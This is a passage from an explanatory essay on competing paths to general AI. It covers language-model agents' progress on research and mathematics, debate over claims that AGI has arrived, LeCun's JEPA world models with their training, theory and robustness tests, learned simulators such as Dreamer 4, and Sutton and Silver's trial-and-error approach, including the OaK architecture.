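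Data from real work now allow a better check. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October 2026, its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours. These rates are far below what a 27-hour horizon would suggest. They also varied widely by kind of task, with agents succeeding 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

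In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that the famous charts badly overstate both the level and the growth of AI ability. He calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. He is right about the level, but growth is less clear because it depends on the success rate chosen. OpenAI's agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than on tasks half as long in March. By a rough extrapolation from these two groups, the length of task they complete 23% of the time grew about four- or fivefold in seven months, at least as fast as METR's trend. Naam finds much slower growth at the 80% rate, which matters more to an employer who wants to leave an agent unsupervised.

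### New mathematics

Language models' results on open problems in mathematics can't be dismissed as repeating what humans already know how to do. A skeptic can make that objection to METR's tasks, because METR rates them by how long a human expert would need. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. They contained solutions or progress on 372 problems, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. OpenAI withdrew the three because of a sign error. About 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean*.

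In *New Math from OpenAI*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The model made progress on about 9% of them. These were research problems, so that rate is better than it may sound. The developers did not devise a method for each problem, so Chollet's complaint about the 1960s program ANALOGY, that its author had worked out how to solve the problems himself, does not apply here.

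Later that month, AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption of theoretical computer science. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a problem that gives a list of conditions on n yes-or-no variables, each involving at most three of them, and asks whether some assignment meets them all. Trying every assignment takes up to 2^n steps. Researchers had found faster methods, but the running time still grew as 2^(cn) for some fixed fraction c. The hypothesis said that no method could avoid growth of this form, and many proofs that other problems are hard depended on it.

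Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described a better method in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. The notation o(n) means that the exponent eventually becomes smaller than any fixed fraction of n, the number of variables. For example, if the exponent were the square root of n, a problem with 10,000 variables would take 2^100 steps instead of 2^10,000. An internal Claude model found the core algorithm on October 16 with no human input. OpenAI released its own refutation on October 26, with a computer-checked proof. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Whether 3-SAT has a truly fast algorithm is still an open question, known as the P versus NP problem.

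These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that language models can only recombine what people have written, unless "recombine" is defined broadly enough to include most of what mathematicians do. They are weaker evidence of generality, because developers can provide exact checking and unlimited practice more readily in mathematics than in any other field. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that the recent speedup was concentrated in mathematics and programming. We can also infer little from the results about learning efficiency in Chollet's sense, since nobody outside the companies knows how much relevant training the models had.

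### Claims that AGI has arrived

At a briefing in September 2026, Brockman welcomed listeners to "the AGI era" and also said, "For me personally, I do think we're there," according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra As AI Race Intensifies*. He left users to decide whether GPT-6 Astra meets the definition, Fried (2026) reports in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. OpenAI made no formal claim of AGI in its launch materials, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*.

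The published evidence did not show that Astra meets the definition of general intelligence in OpenAI's charter. Business Standard reports that Astra scored 72.6% on a test of operating a computer and 41.4% on one of automating office workflows. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave no score for Astra on GDPval, the company's test of valuable tasks in 44 occupations. OpenAI did highlight Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of unfamiliar games that have little to do with paid work.

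Four academics had made a more careful case in *Nature* in February. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) concluded that "by reasonable standards" some artificial systems are generally intelligent (quoted in Daily Nous, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*). They don't require perfection or mastery of every task, because no individual human would meet that standard. Their evidence includes gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, help proving theorems, scientific hypotheses that experiments later confirmed, and readers' preference for a model's literary writing over that of human experts.

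They also cite a Turing test from March 2025, in which people took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they chose the actual humans. This is less impressive than it looks because the researchers had told the model to play a particular kind of person, and without that instruction its rate was only 36%. GPT-4.5 solved about 37% of the AIME problems, so passing for human in a short chat evidently does not require strong reasoning.

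Chen and colleagues' argument about breadth is stronger. We would call a person who could do everything on their list generally intelligent, but that inference relies on human abilities tending to go together, and in language models they often don't. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful. A human researcher with the same record in mathematics and programming would probably have produced at least one useful evaluation. The models are improving at this too. METR rates newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 as borderline, whereas those of a year earlier were clearly inadequate.

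### Who expects more of the same to be enough

In early 2025, most AI researchers doubted that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed 475 people, most of them academics, for a report on the future of AI research, and 76% thought this was unlikely or very unlikely. The survey predates most of the progress described above, so it may not reflect current opinion. The question was also ambiguous, because reinforcement learning on checkable answers was just coming into use and it was unclear whether it counted as a "current approach".

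In a more recent poll, conducted in April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting world events, when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives median answers of 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters, assuming that it happens this century. This is a much higher bar than Chen and colleagues', and a late date doesn't imply a new design. The panel also answered before the October results. Still, these forecasts are hard to reconcile with Brockman's view that AGI is already here.

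Even some who expect AGI soon doubt that the current pace will last. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, attributes the faster growth to companies' rapid increase in spending on reinforcement learning. That spending could grow very quickly while it was a small share of the total budget, but once it makes up a sizable share, it can grow only as fast as the budget itself. The essay predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, but METR's November figures show no sign of one yet.

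AI could keep progress fast by helping to develop better AI. METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic and estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, as of October 2026, METR attributed most of the speedup to AI and saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks. If this continues, language models may help researchers find whatever language models lack. They would then be important to reaching AGI even if AGI turned out to be a different kind of system.

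The modest claim that language models will be part of a general system is already partly true. The systems in use combine a model with search, code and a harness, and general-purpose language models can steer a simulated humanoid robot with some success. It is unclear whether such systems also need a different kind of learned model. Brockman told Kantrowitz that ChatGPT's image generator uses the GPT design, while OpenAI's Sora video models belong to a separate line of technology. "Text model" is therefore a loose term for GPT models. OpenAI has stopped offering video generation because it lacks the computing power to pursue both lines. When Kantrowitz asked whether the company might be missing something by concentrating on text models, Brockman answered, "absolutely, yes". OpenAI is continuing the Sora research for use in robotics.

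## The case for models that predict the physical world

LeCun thinks OpenAI's GPT models and Sora are both the wrong route to human-level intelligence. He wants systems to learn a world model, which predicts how a situation will change, often in response to an action. Sora predicts what a scene will look like in full detail, whereas LeCun's model would predict a compressed description of the future that leaves out unpredictable details.

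Yann LeCun set out this plan in 2022, in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. In November 2025 he left Meta and founded Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs to pursue it. The company raised $1.03 billion in its first large funding round, according to Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*. He acknowledges that language models are becoming very good at writing code and expects them to become even more useful, in remarks quoted in The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*.

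### Why LeCun would leave out most of the picture

In a black-and-white video of a ball rolling past a tree on a windy day, the leaves might cover 10,000 pixels, each flickering unpredictably between 0 and 1, and the ball might cover 50. A model that minimizes squared error does best by predicting 0.5 for every leaf pixel, for an error of 0.25 each, or 2,500 in total. Putting the ball in the wrong place adds at most 100. So a model that can't predict the ball's motion has an error at most 4% higher than one that predicts it perfectly, even though a robot would need to predict the motion of the ball and not the leaves.

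Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) make the same argument in *V-JEPA 2*, a paper from LeCun's time at Meta. They want a model to learn the predictable parts of a scene, such as the path of a moving object, and to ignore unpredictable details, such as the exact position of each blade of grass.

This is a better argument that pixel prediction is inefficient than that it must fail. Training cannot lower the error on the leaves, so a model still gains by learning to predict the ball, just as a text predictor gained by learning addition. Modern video generators also avoid the gray blur that comes from averaging possible futures, because they pick one plausible future, though they still spend a lot of computation on the leaves.

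LeCun accepts that prediction works well for text, because a language model can give a probability to every possible next token, while nobody can list every possible next video frame. He objects that text leaves out too much of what people know about the physical world, and that language models lack a lasting memory of their experiences. In talks he has also argued that their mistakes accumulate, because each new token carries a small risk of sending an answer irrecoverably off course. This assumes that a model can't correct its mistakes, but reasoning models often do. Errors also accumulate in world models, which has been one of the main problems with LeCun's alternative.

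### How a JEPA learns

LeCun's design is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. In *LeWorldModel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) trained a JEPA on recordings of simulated tasks. The recordings contained only video frames and the actions taken, with no rewards or task descriptions.

The first part of the model is the encoder, a network with about 5 million parameters that compresses each frame into a latent representation of 192 numbers. For comparison, a color frame of 256 by 256 pixels contains 196,608 numbers. The second part is the predictor, which has about 10 million parameters and predicts the next latent from the actions and the latents of the last few frames.

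During training, the encoder also processes the actual next frame, and the loss is the squared distance between the predicted latent and the actual one. If latents had only two numbers, a prediction of (0.5, 1.0) and an actual latent of (0.7, 0.9) would give a loss of 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05. Training adjusts both networks to lower this loss. The encoder tends to omit fluttering leaves because they would make the latent harder to predict.

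The easiest latent to predict is one that contains no information. If the encoder maps every frame to the same 192 numbers, the predictor can reach zero loss, but the model is useless. Researchers call this collapse. V-JEPA 2 avoids it by computing the targets with a second encoder, whose weights are a slowly moving average of the first one's. This works in practice, though nobody fully understands why. Another JEPA, PLDM, instead uses a loss with seven terms, which is hard to tune.

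*LeJEPA* (2025), by Randall Balestriero and LeCun, introduced a simpler remedy called sketched isotropic Gaussian regularization, or SIGReg. It adds a penalty unless the latents in a batch are spread out like a multidimensional bell curve, equally wide in every direction. To compute the penalty, the training program picks random directions (1,024 of them in LeWorldModel) and projects all the latents onto each one, which turns every latent into a single number h. For each direction it then calculates φ(t), the average of e^(ith) over the batch, and compares it with the value for a standard bell curve:

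penalty = ∫ w(t) × |φ(t) − e^(−t²/2)|² dt,

where w(t) is a weight that keeps the total finite. If all the latents have collapsed to zero, φ(t) is 1 everywhere. At t = 2 the bell curve's value is only 0.135, so the penalty is large. A classical theorem by Cramér and Wold guarantees that latents which match the bell curve in every direction have the desired distribution overall. LeWorldModel's full loss is the prediction loss plus 0.1 times the average penalty.

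Balestriero and LeCun chose this shape because they could prove that it minimizes the worst-case error on later tasks that aren't known in advance. Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, reply that real tasks have structure and are not the worst case. They also show that SIGReg can miss a partial collapse. Using batches of 256 latents with 64 numbers each, they searched for latents that satisfied SIGReg but varied in fewer than 64 dimensions. The test behind SIGReg accepted all the batches that varied in only 48 dimensions and 90% of those that varied in only 32. Larger batches made the test stricter, but more random directions did not.

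Their replacement for SIGReg matched LeJEPA's accuracy on a standard image-recognition test with 4.7 times fewer passes through the data. The result suggests that the basic idea of a JEPA does not depend on SIGReg, though the reduction in training passes may not carry over to models that predict the effects of actions.

### Planning with latents

To use LeWorldModel, someone supplies a picture of the goal, and the encoder turns this picture and the current frame into latents. A planning program then draws many random action sequences and runs each one through the predictor, feeding every predicted latent back in as the start of the next step. It scores each sequence by the squared distance between the final latent and the goal's latent. With two-number latents and a goal at (3, 1), a sequence that ends at (1, 1) scores 4, and one that ends at (2.5, 1) scores 0.25. The program keeps the sequences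 with the lowest scores, draws new ones that resemble them, and repeats this several times.

The program carries out only the first few actions of the best plan, then takes a new frame and plans again, which gives prediction errors less time to build up. The model's weights stay fixed throughout, and the program can pursue a new goal as soon as it gets a picture of that goal. A system that has learned a single skill by trial and error would usually need more training.

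### Robot arms and small simulations

Assran and colleagues tried this on real robots. They first trained an encoder with a billion parameters on more than a million hours of internet video by hiding parts of each clip and having the model predict the latents of the hidden parts. Internet videos don't include motor commands, so the researchers then froze the encoder and trained a predictor on less than 62 hours of recordings from a robot arm, which included its movements. The recordings contained both successes and failures, without labels to distinguish them.

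They tested the result on arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the recordings, running ten trials of each task in each laboratory. They compared it with Octo, a robot policy trained to imitate recorded movements, which they had adapted to the same kind of arm. The table gives average success rates.

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
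| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 65% |

These are good results for so little robot data, but the researchers helped the robot. For the last two tasks, they supplied pictures of two intermediate stages, with the object in the gripper and then near its destination, so people did part of the planning. That may be why the arm was better at picking up and placing the box than at just grasping it. The researchers also tried several camera positions by hand until they found one that worked.

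In one laboratory, V-JEPA 2's developers also planned robot actions with Cosmos, a video generator they had adapted to the same recordings. Cosmos took four minutes to choose each action, while V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds and considered ten times as many candidates. Cosmos never completed a pick-and-place task. These results support LeCun's point about efficiency, but they aren't a clean test of predicting pixels against predicting latents, because Cosmos also works internally with compressed frames. In addition, V-JEPA 2's developers adapted Cosmos themselves, in what they believed was the first attempt to control a robot with it.

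LeWorldModel is far smaller, with 15 million parameters, and trains on a single graphics processor in a few hours. It plans in under a second, up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM, a rival that relies on a large pretrained image encoder. In its main test, Push-T, a simulated task of pushing a T-shaped block into a target position, it beat both PLDM and DINO-WM. On the simplest task, moving between two rooms, it did worse than both. Maes and colleagues suspect that SIGReg is the cause, because it pushes latents to spread across 192 dimensions when the situation has only a few.

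The latents seem to contain some physics. A linear formula can recover the block's position from them almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.99) and its angle fairly well (0.90). Maes and colleagues also borrowed a test from infant psychology that measures surprise at impossible events. The model's prediction error jumped when an object teleported but did not rise significantly when an object changed color.

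### When the latents match the world

Good probing results don't guarantee that a model has found the variables that govern a scene. In May 2026, Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero proved in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* that a model must find these variables under certain conditions.

Let z be the list of true variables, such as positions and angles, which some unknown process turns into images. The theorem assumes that the variables are independent, that each follows a bell curve, and that from one view to the next they change as

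z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) × η,

where η is fresh bell-curve noise and ρ, between 0 and 1, sets how similar the views are. It also assumes that the encoder outputs as many numbers as there are variables, and that SIGReg has fully succeeded. Training then pulls the latents of the two views together, and the encoders with the lowest possible loss are exactly those whose latents are a rotation or mirror image of z.

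The proof depends on how quickly different features change. Any output of the encoder is a mixture of linear, quadratic, cubic and higher-order functions of the true variables. A linear function has a correlation of ρ between the two views, a quadratic one ρ² and a cubic one ρ³. If ρ is 0.9, a purely linear output has a correlation of 0.9, while one that is half linear and half quadratic (by share of variance) has 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.81 = 0.855. Training rewards a high correlation, so any nonlinear part increases the loss. The researchers checked their proofs by computer, taking some standard background results as given.

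Because of the rotation, a single latent number may mix variables such as position and speed. This does no harm in many kinds of planning. Rotating a space leaves all its distances unchanged, so the same plan still ends nearest to the goal. Klindt and colleagues prove this for any planning objective that a rotation does not affect. The mixing can cause problems for a rule such as "keep the speed below 3", because the rule refers to one particular variable. *DSReg* (2026) proposes a method for separating the variables.

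The most doubtful assumption is that the world's variables follow a bell curve. A second theorem shows that among worlds with independent variables, additive noise and statistics that stay the same between views, only those with bell-curve variables give the guarantee. A door that is either open or shut breaks this condition. Klindt and colleagues argue that many useful variables are sums of many small effects, which tend toward a bell curve, but they admit that they have no evidence for this beyond the argument. Recovery at least worsens gradually when the encoder falls slightly short of the training target.

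They tested the theory on images of a simulated arm with two joints. When they sampled joint angles as the theorem requires, exploring evenly in all directions, the latents matched the true angles with an R² of 0.95. (R² here is the share of variation that a linear fit explains.) When the angles came from recordings of a policy pursuing goals, R² never exceeded 0.5. That figure measures how much of the variation in the latents the angles explain. In the opposite direction, the latents explained about 80% of the variation in each angle at the best spacing between frames. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun's World Model Earns a Formal Proof* (2026) is therefore too harsh in presenting the 0.5 as a limit on how well the model recovered the angles.

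Training on goal-directed data distorts the model's latents somewhat, since paths that are straight in the latents are bent in the real joint angles. Random movement is hard to use instead, because a robot that moves its joints at random will rarely stack two cups. But LeWorldModel learned to control the same kind of arm from goal-directed recordings and beat both its rivals, so a model can be useful for control without meeting the theorem's conditions.

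The theorem also covers only the encoder. Nobody has proved a similar guarantee for the part that predicts what an action will do.

### What a change of color does

In the same month, LeCun's collaborators published *stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026), a test platform that lets researchers alter a simulated task in controlled ways. They first compared several systems on unaltered tasks. On Push-T, LeWorldModel succeeded 94% of the time, DINO-WM 92%, PLDM 78% and a simple policy that imitates experts 75%. On a task that required moving a cube with a simulated arm, the imitation policy succeeded 84% of the time and LeWorldModel 72%.

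Then they changed the appearance of Push-T. The figures below are success rates without any retraining.

| Change | LeWorldModel | PLDM | DINO-WM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 50.8% | 50.8% | 20% |
| Color of the agent | 12% | 8% | 18% |
| Color of the block | 22% | 18% | 18% |
| Color of the background | 6% | 6% | 10% |
| Size of the agent | 22% | 18% | 4% |
| Shape of the agent | 26% | 52% | 18% |

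The starting figure of 50.8% is much lower than the 94% in the first comparison, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable. The platform can take starting positions and goals from recordings or choose them at random, which may account for some of the gap. In the table, LeWorldModel succeeded about three quarters less often when the agent changed color and nearly nine tenths less often when the background did, although neither change affects how the block moves.

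*When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (2026) points out that Push-T always draws the agent in blue, the block in gray and the goal in green. Training only on such images gives a model no evidence that the colors can vary. DINO-WM's success rate fell little when the color of the agent or block changed, perhaps because its encoder had trained on about 124 million varied images, but the rate was already low. More varied training might solve much of this problem. Sensitivity to color is still awkward for a design meant to ignore irrelevant details, because a JEPA learns to drop what is unpredictable, and the colors in Push-T are perfectly predictable.

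The surprise test had not revealed this. More generally, Maes and colleagues found that LeWorldModel's prediction error did not reliably indicate whether its plans would succeed.

### Learned simulators

Other researchers build world models that do generate images, so that AI agents can practice things that would be slow, expensive or dangerous in reality. In August 2025, Google DeepMind announced Genie 3, which turns a written description into a scene that a person or an agent can move around in. It generates 24 frames per second and keeps a scene consistent for a few minutes.

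Developers can also let an agent practice in a learned simulator. They first train a model on recordings to predict the next moment from the current one and an action, and also to predict rewards. They then start the model from a recorded situation and let the agent choose an action. The model predicts the result and the reward, and the agent chooses again. Over many simulated attempts, training makes the rewarding choices more likely. The finished agent can act without a world model, whereas LeWorldModel needs one for every decision.

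Danijar Hafner, Wilson Yan and Timothy Lillicrap used this method for Dreamer 4, an agent they described in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025). It learned to obtain diamonds in the video game Minecraft without playing the real game during training. Obtaining a diamond can take more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. The agent succeeded in fewer than 1% of its attempts, but each success required a long chain of earlier steps, such as making tools and finding iron, all of which it had learned from recordings and simulated play.

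An agent that practices in a simulator may learn to exploit the simulator's mistakes. TD-MPC2, another system in the *stable-worldmodel* comparison, plans with a learned model and may have had a similar problem. It succeeded on only 12% of Push-T trials when it had to learn from recordings alone. Maes and colleagues suspect that it chose actions unlike any in the recordings, for which its model's predictions were wrong. Letting the agent collect new data in the real environment helps correct such errors, but this requires the slow and risky trials that the simulator was supposed to replace.

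World Labs, co-founded by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, focuses on the shape of scenes. Li argues that AI needs "spatial intelligence" to understand the physical world. The company's first commercial model, Marble, makes editable 3D environments from text, photos or 3D models, according to SiliconANGLE's *World Labs launches Marble, a commercial world model* (2025). Its successor, Atlas, can build a detailed 3D environment from a single image, as SiliconANGLE's *Fei-Fei Li’s World Labs debuts Atlas, a world model showcase* reports. World Labs released Atlas on November 12, 2026, weeks after announcing that it was joining the chipmaker AMD, according to its *Research & Insights*. A 3D scene records where things are, but a robot that practices in it also needs a way to predict what its actions will do.

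LeCun considers generating pixels a wasteful way to model the world for action, for the reason the leaves illustrate. His approach still resembles Dreamer 4, which also predicts compressed latents. The main difference is that Dreamer 4's developers train those latents to contain enough detail to redraw the frame. This makes collapse impossible, since a latent that is always the same can't be used to redraw different frames, and it lets people see what the model predicts. A JEPA avoids the computation of redrawing frames, but it needs something like SIGReg to prevent collapse, and its developers have to train a separate decoder to see its predictions.

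A generated world is also useful in itself, for example as a video game, while LeWorldModel's 192 numbers can't be used that way. Fortune (2026) describes Overworld, a start-up whose video-game scenes adapt as a character moves through them, but adds that near-term uses for world models are less obvious than those for AI coding tools.

### An old idea, and one that language models may share

World models are decades old. Control engineers used predictive models to choose actions in the 1960s and 1970s. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook, first published in 1995, describes agents that keep track of how the world changes and what their own actions do. LeCun wrote in his 2022 paper that others had already proposed almost all of its ideas in some form.

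The way people get the model has changed. Early engineers wrote equations for a particular machine, which works well for a chemical plant and badly for a kitchen. V-JEPA 2 learned its model from raw video and then from a small amount of robot data. The age of the idea is therefore not much of an objection to the recent work, but it does mean "uses a world model" describes a very wide range of systems and is of little help in judging how good any of them is.

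A more serious challenge is that language models may learn world models without anyone designing them to. The network trained on Othello moves formed an internal representation of the board, and GPT-6 Astra wrote its own small symbolic models of unfamiliar games. If predicting text or writing code can produce such models, a separate architecture may be unnecessary.

The quality of these hidden models varies. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a network on sequences of turns from taxi rides in New York. It gave valid directions almost every time, yet the street map implied by its answers contained streets that don't exist. When it was forced to take occasional detours, its directions failed far more often. LeWorldModel's trouble with colors is similar. Both models did very well on familiar problems without learning the underlying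 rules in a form that still worked after a small change, so training on pixels instead of words does not by itself fix this weakness.

### From good predictions to distant goals

Even a model that accurately predicts the next moment may not help much in reaching a distant goal. In *LeMario*, Benjamin Bai (2026) describes rebuilding LeWorldModel from scratch and training it on the video game Super Mario Bros. The model predicted five steps ahead better than strong baselines, and planning with it could move Mario to within a few pixels of a nearby target. When the goal was farther into the level, Mario could not reliably jump over the first major obstacle.

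Planning far ahead is hard partly because prediction errors grow. If each step made the error 10% larger, it would be 2.6 times as large after 10 steps and 117 times as large after 50. The number of possible plans also grows exponentially with their length. Better prediction would reduce the errors, but the planner would still need a way to judge which situations count as progress. For example, getting around a wall may require first moving away from the goal. A planner that looks only a few steps ahead and judges progress by distance to the goal will then stay at the wall.

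LeCun's 2022 design addresses this, at least on paper. It includes a hierarchy of JEPAs, in which higher levels predict further ahead in less detail. A person travelling from New York to Paris, for example, first plans to get to the airport and only later works out how to stand up from the chair. The design also includes a network that learns to estimate how bad a situation will turn out to be in the long run, so the planner would not have to rely on distance to a goal picture. V-JEPA 2 and LeWorldModel have neither feature. Assran and colleagues and Maes and colleagues both list longer planning as future work.

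### What AMI Labs has shown so far

AMI Labs presented itself from the start as a long-term research project. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, said it would not release a product within three months, the way an ordinary start-up would. Financial Express reported that the company planned to prioritize releasing open-source code. LeBrun also predicted that within six months every company would call itself a world-model company to raise money.

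About six months later, in September 2026, TechCrunch reported that leading world-model developers, including AMI, were being very secretive about their progress, according to a summary in ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026). Secrecy is normal for a start-up with competitors, but it makes it hard to judge whether a billion dollars has been enough to solve the problems with distant goals and unfamiliar colors.

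Most of the public evidence for LeCun's approach therefore comes from his academic work. The 2026 papers on LeWorldModel, the theorem and the test platform all list his affiliation as New York University, and the models in them are small. In their latest study, from October 29, LeCun and Balestriero claim that a small, well-trained model can form a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size, according to Cadot's *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM* (2026). In July, AMI's Pascale Fung argued at a major machine-learning conference that JEPAs have a structural advantage over generative world models, according to Leiphone's *AMI Labs 冯雁：AI 迈向现实世界，世界模型不可或缺*. A direct test would be to train a JEPA and a generative model of the same size on the same recordings, then give both the same distant goals.

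## The case for learning from trial and error

V-JEPA 2 and LeWorldModel learn from recordings that people collected. Richard Sutton and David Silver think an intelligent agent should instead generate its own data by acting, observing what happens and doing more of what works. Sutton shared the 2024 Turing Award for helping to found modern reinforcement learning. Silver, his former student, was a key figure behind the game-playing programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero at DeepMind (now Google DeepMind). Like LeCun, both doubt that language models alone will lead to superhuman intelligence, but their main complaint is that these models depend on human knowledge.

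### Why human text might set a ceiling

One argument in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) is that developers have already used most of the human data that could improve a strong model in mathematics, programming and science, or soon will. They add that more text would not help with discoveries that nobody has made. A model trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by spirits, and one trained on reasoning from 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People got past each way of thinking by running experiments and seeing predictions fail, which a model that only imitates people can't do.

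Silver and Sutton have a similar complaint about human ratings. If an expert judges cake recipes by reading them, a model that learns from those verdicts gets no credit for a recipe that looks odd but tastes wonderful. If someone instead bakes the cake and reports how it tasted, the model can learn something the expert did not know. They call the taste report a grounded reward because it measures a consequence of the action.

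The best evidence that imitating people limits how well a system can perform comes from the board game Go. In 2017, Silver's team trained one network to predict the moves of human experts and another, AlphaGo Zero, only by having it play against itself. AlphaGo Zero was worse at predicting expert moves but became the stronger player within a day.

A network that learns by imitation can still outperform the people it imitates. Edwin Zhang and colleagues reported in 2024 that a network trained on games by chess players rated up to 1,000 could play at about 1,500. Players blunder in different ways, so their blunders tend to cancel out when the network picks the most likely move. But this doesn't remove mistakes that everyone makes, which are the ones that matter for new science.

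Silver and Sutton accept some use of human data. One of their main examples is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that started with about 100,000 human proofs and generated a hundred million more by practicing with a proof checker. It was the first program to earn a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. They want future agents to learn like this from years of continuous experience. A health assistant, for example, could follow a person's sleep and activity for months and learn which of its suggestions helped.

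### Return and value

An agent that lives for years needs a way to compare small rewards now with large ones later. Reinforcement learning researchers add up its future rewards, usually counting later ones for less. The total is called the return:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here R₁ is the reward after the next action, R₂ the one after that, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. The value of a situation is the return the agent can expect from that point on, given how it behaves.

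*Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton, Machado and colleagues, 2022) uses an example with two rooms joined by a doorway. The agent starts in one room and gets a reward of 1 for reaching a goal in the other. Between the start and the doorway is a gray patch, where each step gives a reward of −1. With γ at 0.99, the best route goes around the patch and takes 18 moves, so its return is 0.99¹⁷, or about 0.843. Any route through the patch has a negative return, because the agent gets at least one reward of −1 before it reaches the goal, and the earlier reward is discounted less.

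The agent doesn't know these values at first. A common way to learn them is to move each estimate toward the reward just received plus γ times the estimate for the next situation. If the current estimate is 0.5, the reward is 0 and the next estimate is 0.7, the target is 0.693. Moving a tenth of the way there raises the estimate to about 0.519. After many visits, even the estimate for the starting situation reflects the reward at the goal.

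### OaK, step by step

Trial and error works badly when rewards are rare. Suppose a lock has ten dials of ten digits each. If it shows only whether the whole combination is right, random guessing takes about ten billion attempts on average. If each dial clicks when it is right, about a hundred attempts are enough. OaK, short for "options and knowledge", is Sutton's design for an agent that finds its own signals of progress, like those clicks. Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) lists five steps that the agent would repeat throughout its life.

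The agent first constructs a feature, which is something it can detect in its input. At MIT in May 2026, Sutton showed a video of a baby exploring toys and voiced the baby's thoughts, such as whether it could get a toy to make its sound again, according to The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026). The toy's sound could be a feature. In the two-room example, the feature is being in the doorway.

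The agent then sets itself the subtask of attaining the feature. Sutton and colleagues' subtasks still count the ordinary rewards along the way and add a bonus for stopping where the feature is present. With a bonus weight of 1, the agent learns to walk around the gray patch to the doorway. With a weight of 100, it goes straight through the patch, because each move of delay loses it about as much as a penalty does.

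The solution to a subtask is called an option, which is a way of behaving together with a rule for when to stop. "Go to the doorway" and "shake the rattle until it sounds" are options.

Next, the agent learns a model of the option, which predicts how much reward the agent will collect on the way, where it will end up and how long that will take. For the doorway option, the model predicts that the agent will arrive after 12 moves, with no reward or penalty on the way.

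Finally, the agent plans with these models. The goal is six moves from the doorway, so the doorway's value is 0.99⁵, or 0.951. Reaching the doorway from the start takes 12 moves, so the agent multiplies that value by 0.99¹², or 0.886, and gets 0.843 again. It finds the start's value by looking ahead once instead of twelve times. LeCun wants his hierarchy of JEPAs to shorten planning in much the same way.

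Sutton and colleagues found that adding the doorway option made planning much faster than using single moves alone. Adding an option that took the shortest path, even through penalties, made planning slower. They also tried four larger rooms in which a third of moves went in the wrong direction. Their options again gave the fastest progress at first, but planning with single moves alone eventually caught up and ended slightly ahead.

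These experiments leave out the hardest part of OaK. The two-room world had only 72 squares besides the goal, each with its own ready-made feature, and the researchers chose the doorway as the one to pursue. A baby has to work out for itself which of the countless things it could detect are worth pursuing. Sutton told the MIT audience that he could not show large-scale examples of OaK, mainly because neural networks still can't keep learning reliably. He thinks the core of a finished agent might fit in about five pages of code.

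He wants agents to learn so much after release because the world, which contains other agents with equally complex minds, is far more complex than any single agent. Designers therefore can't supply all the right concepts in advance.

### Agents that learn how to adapt

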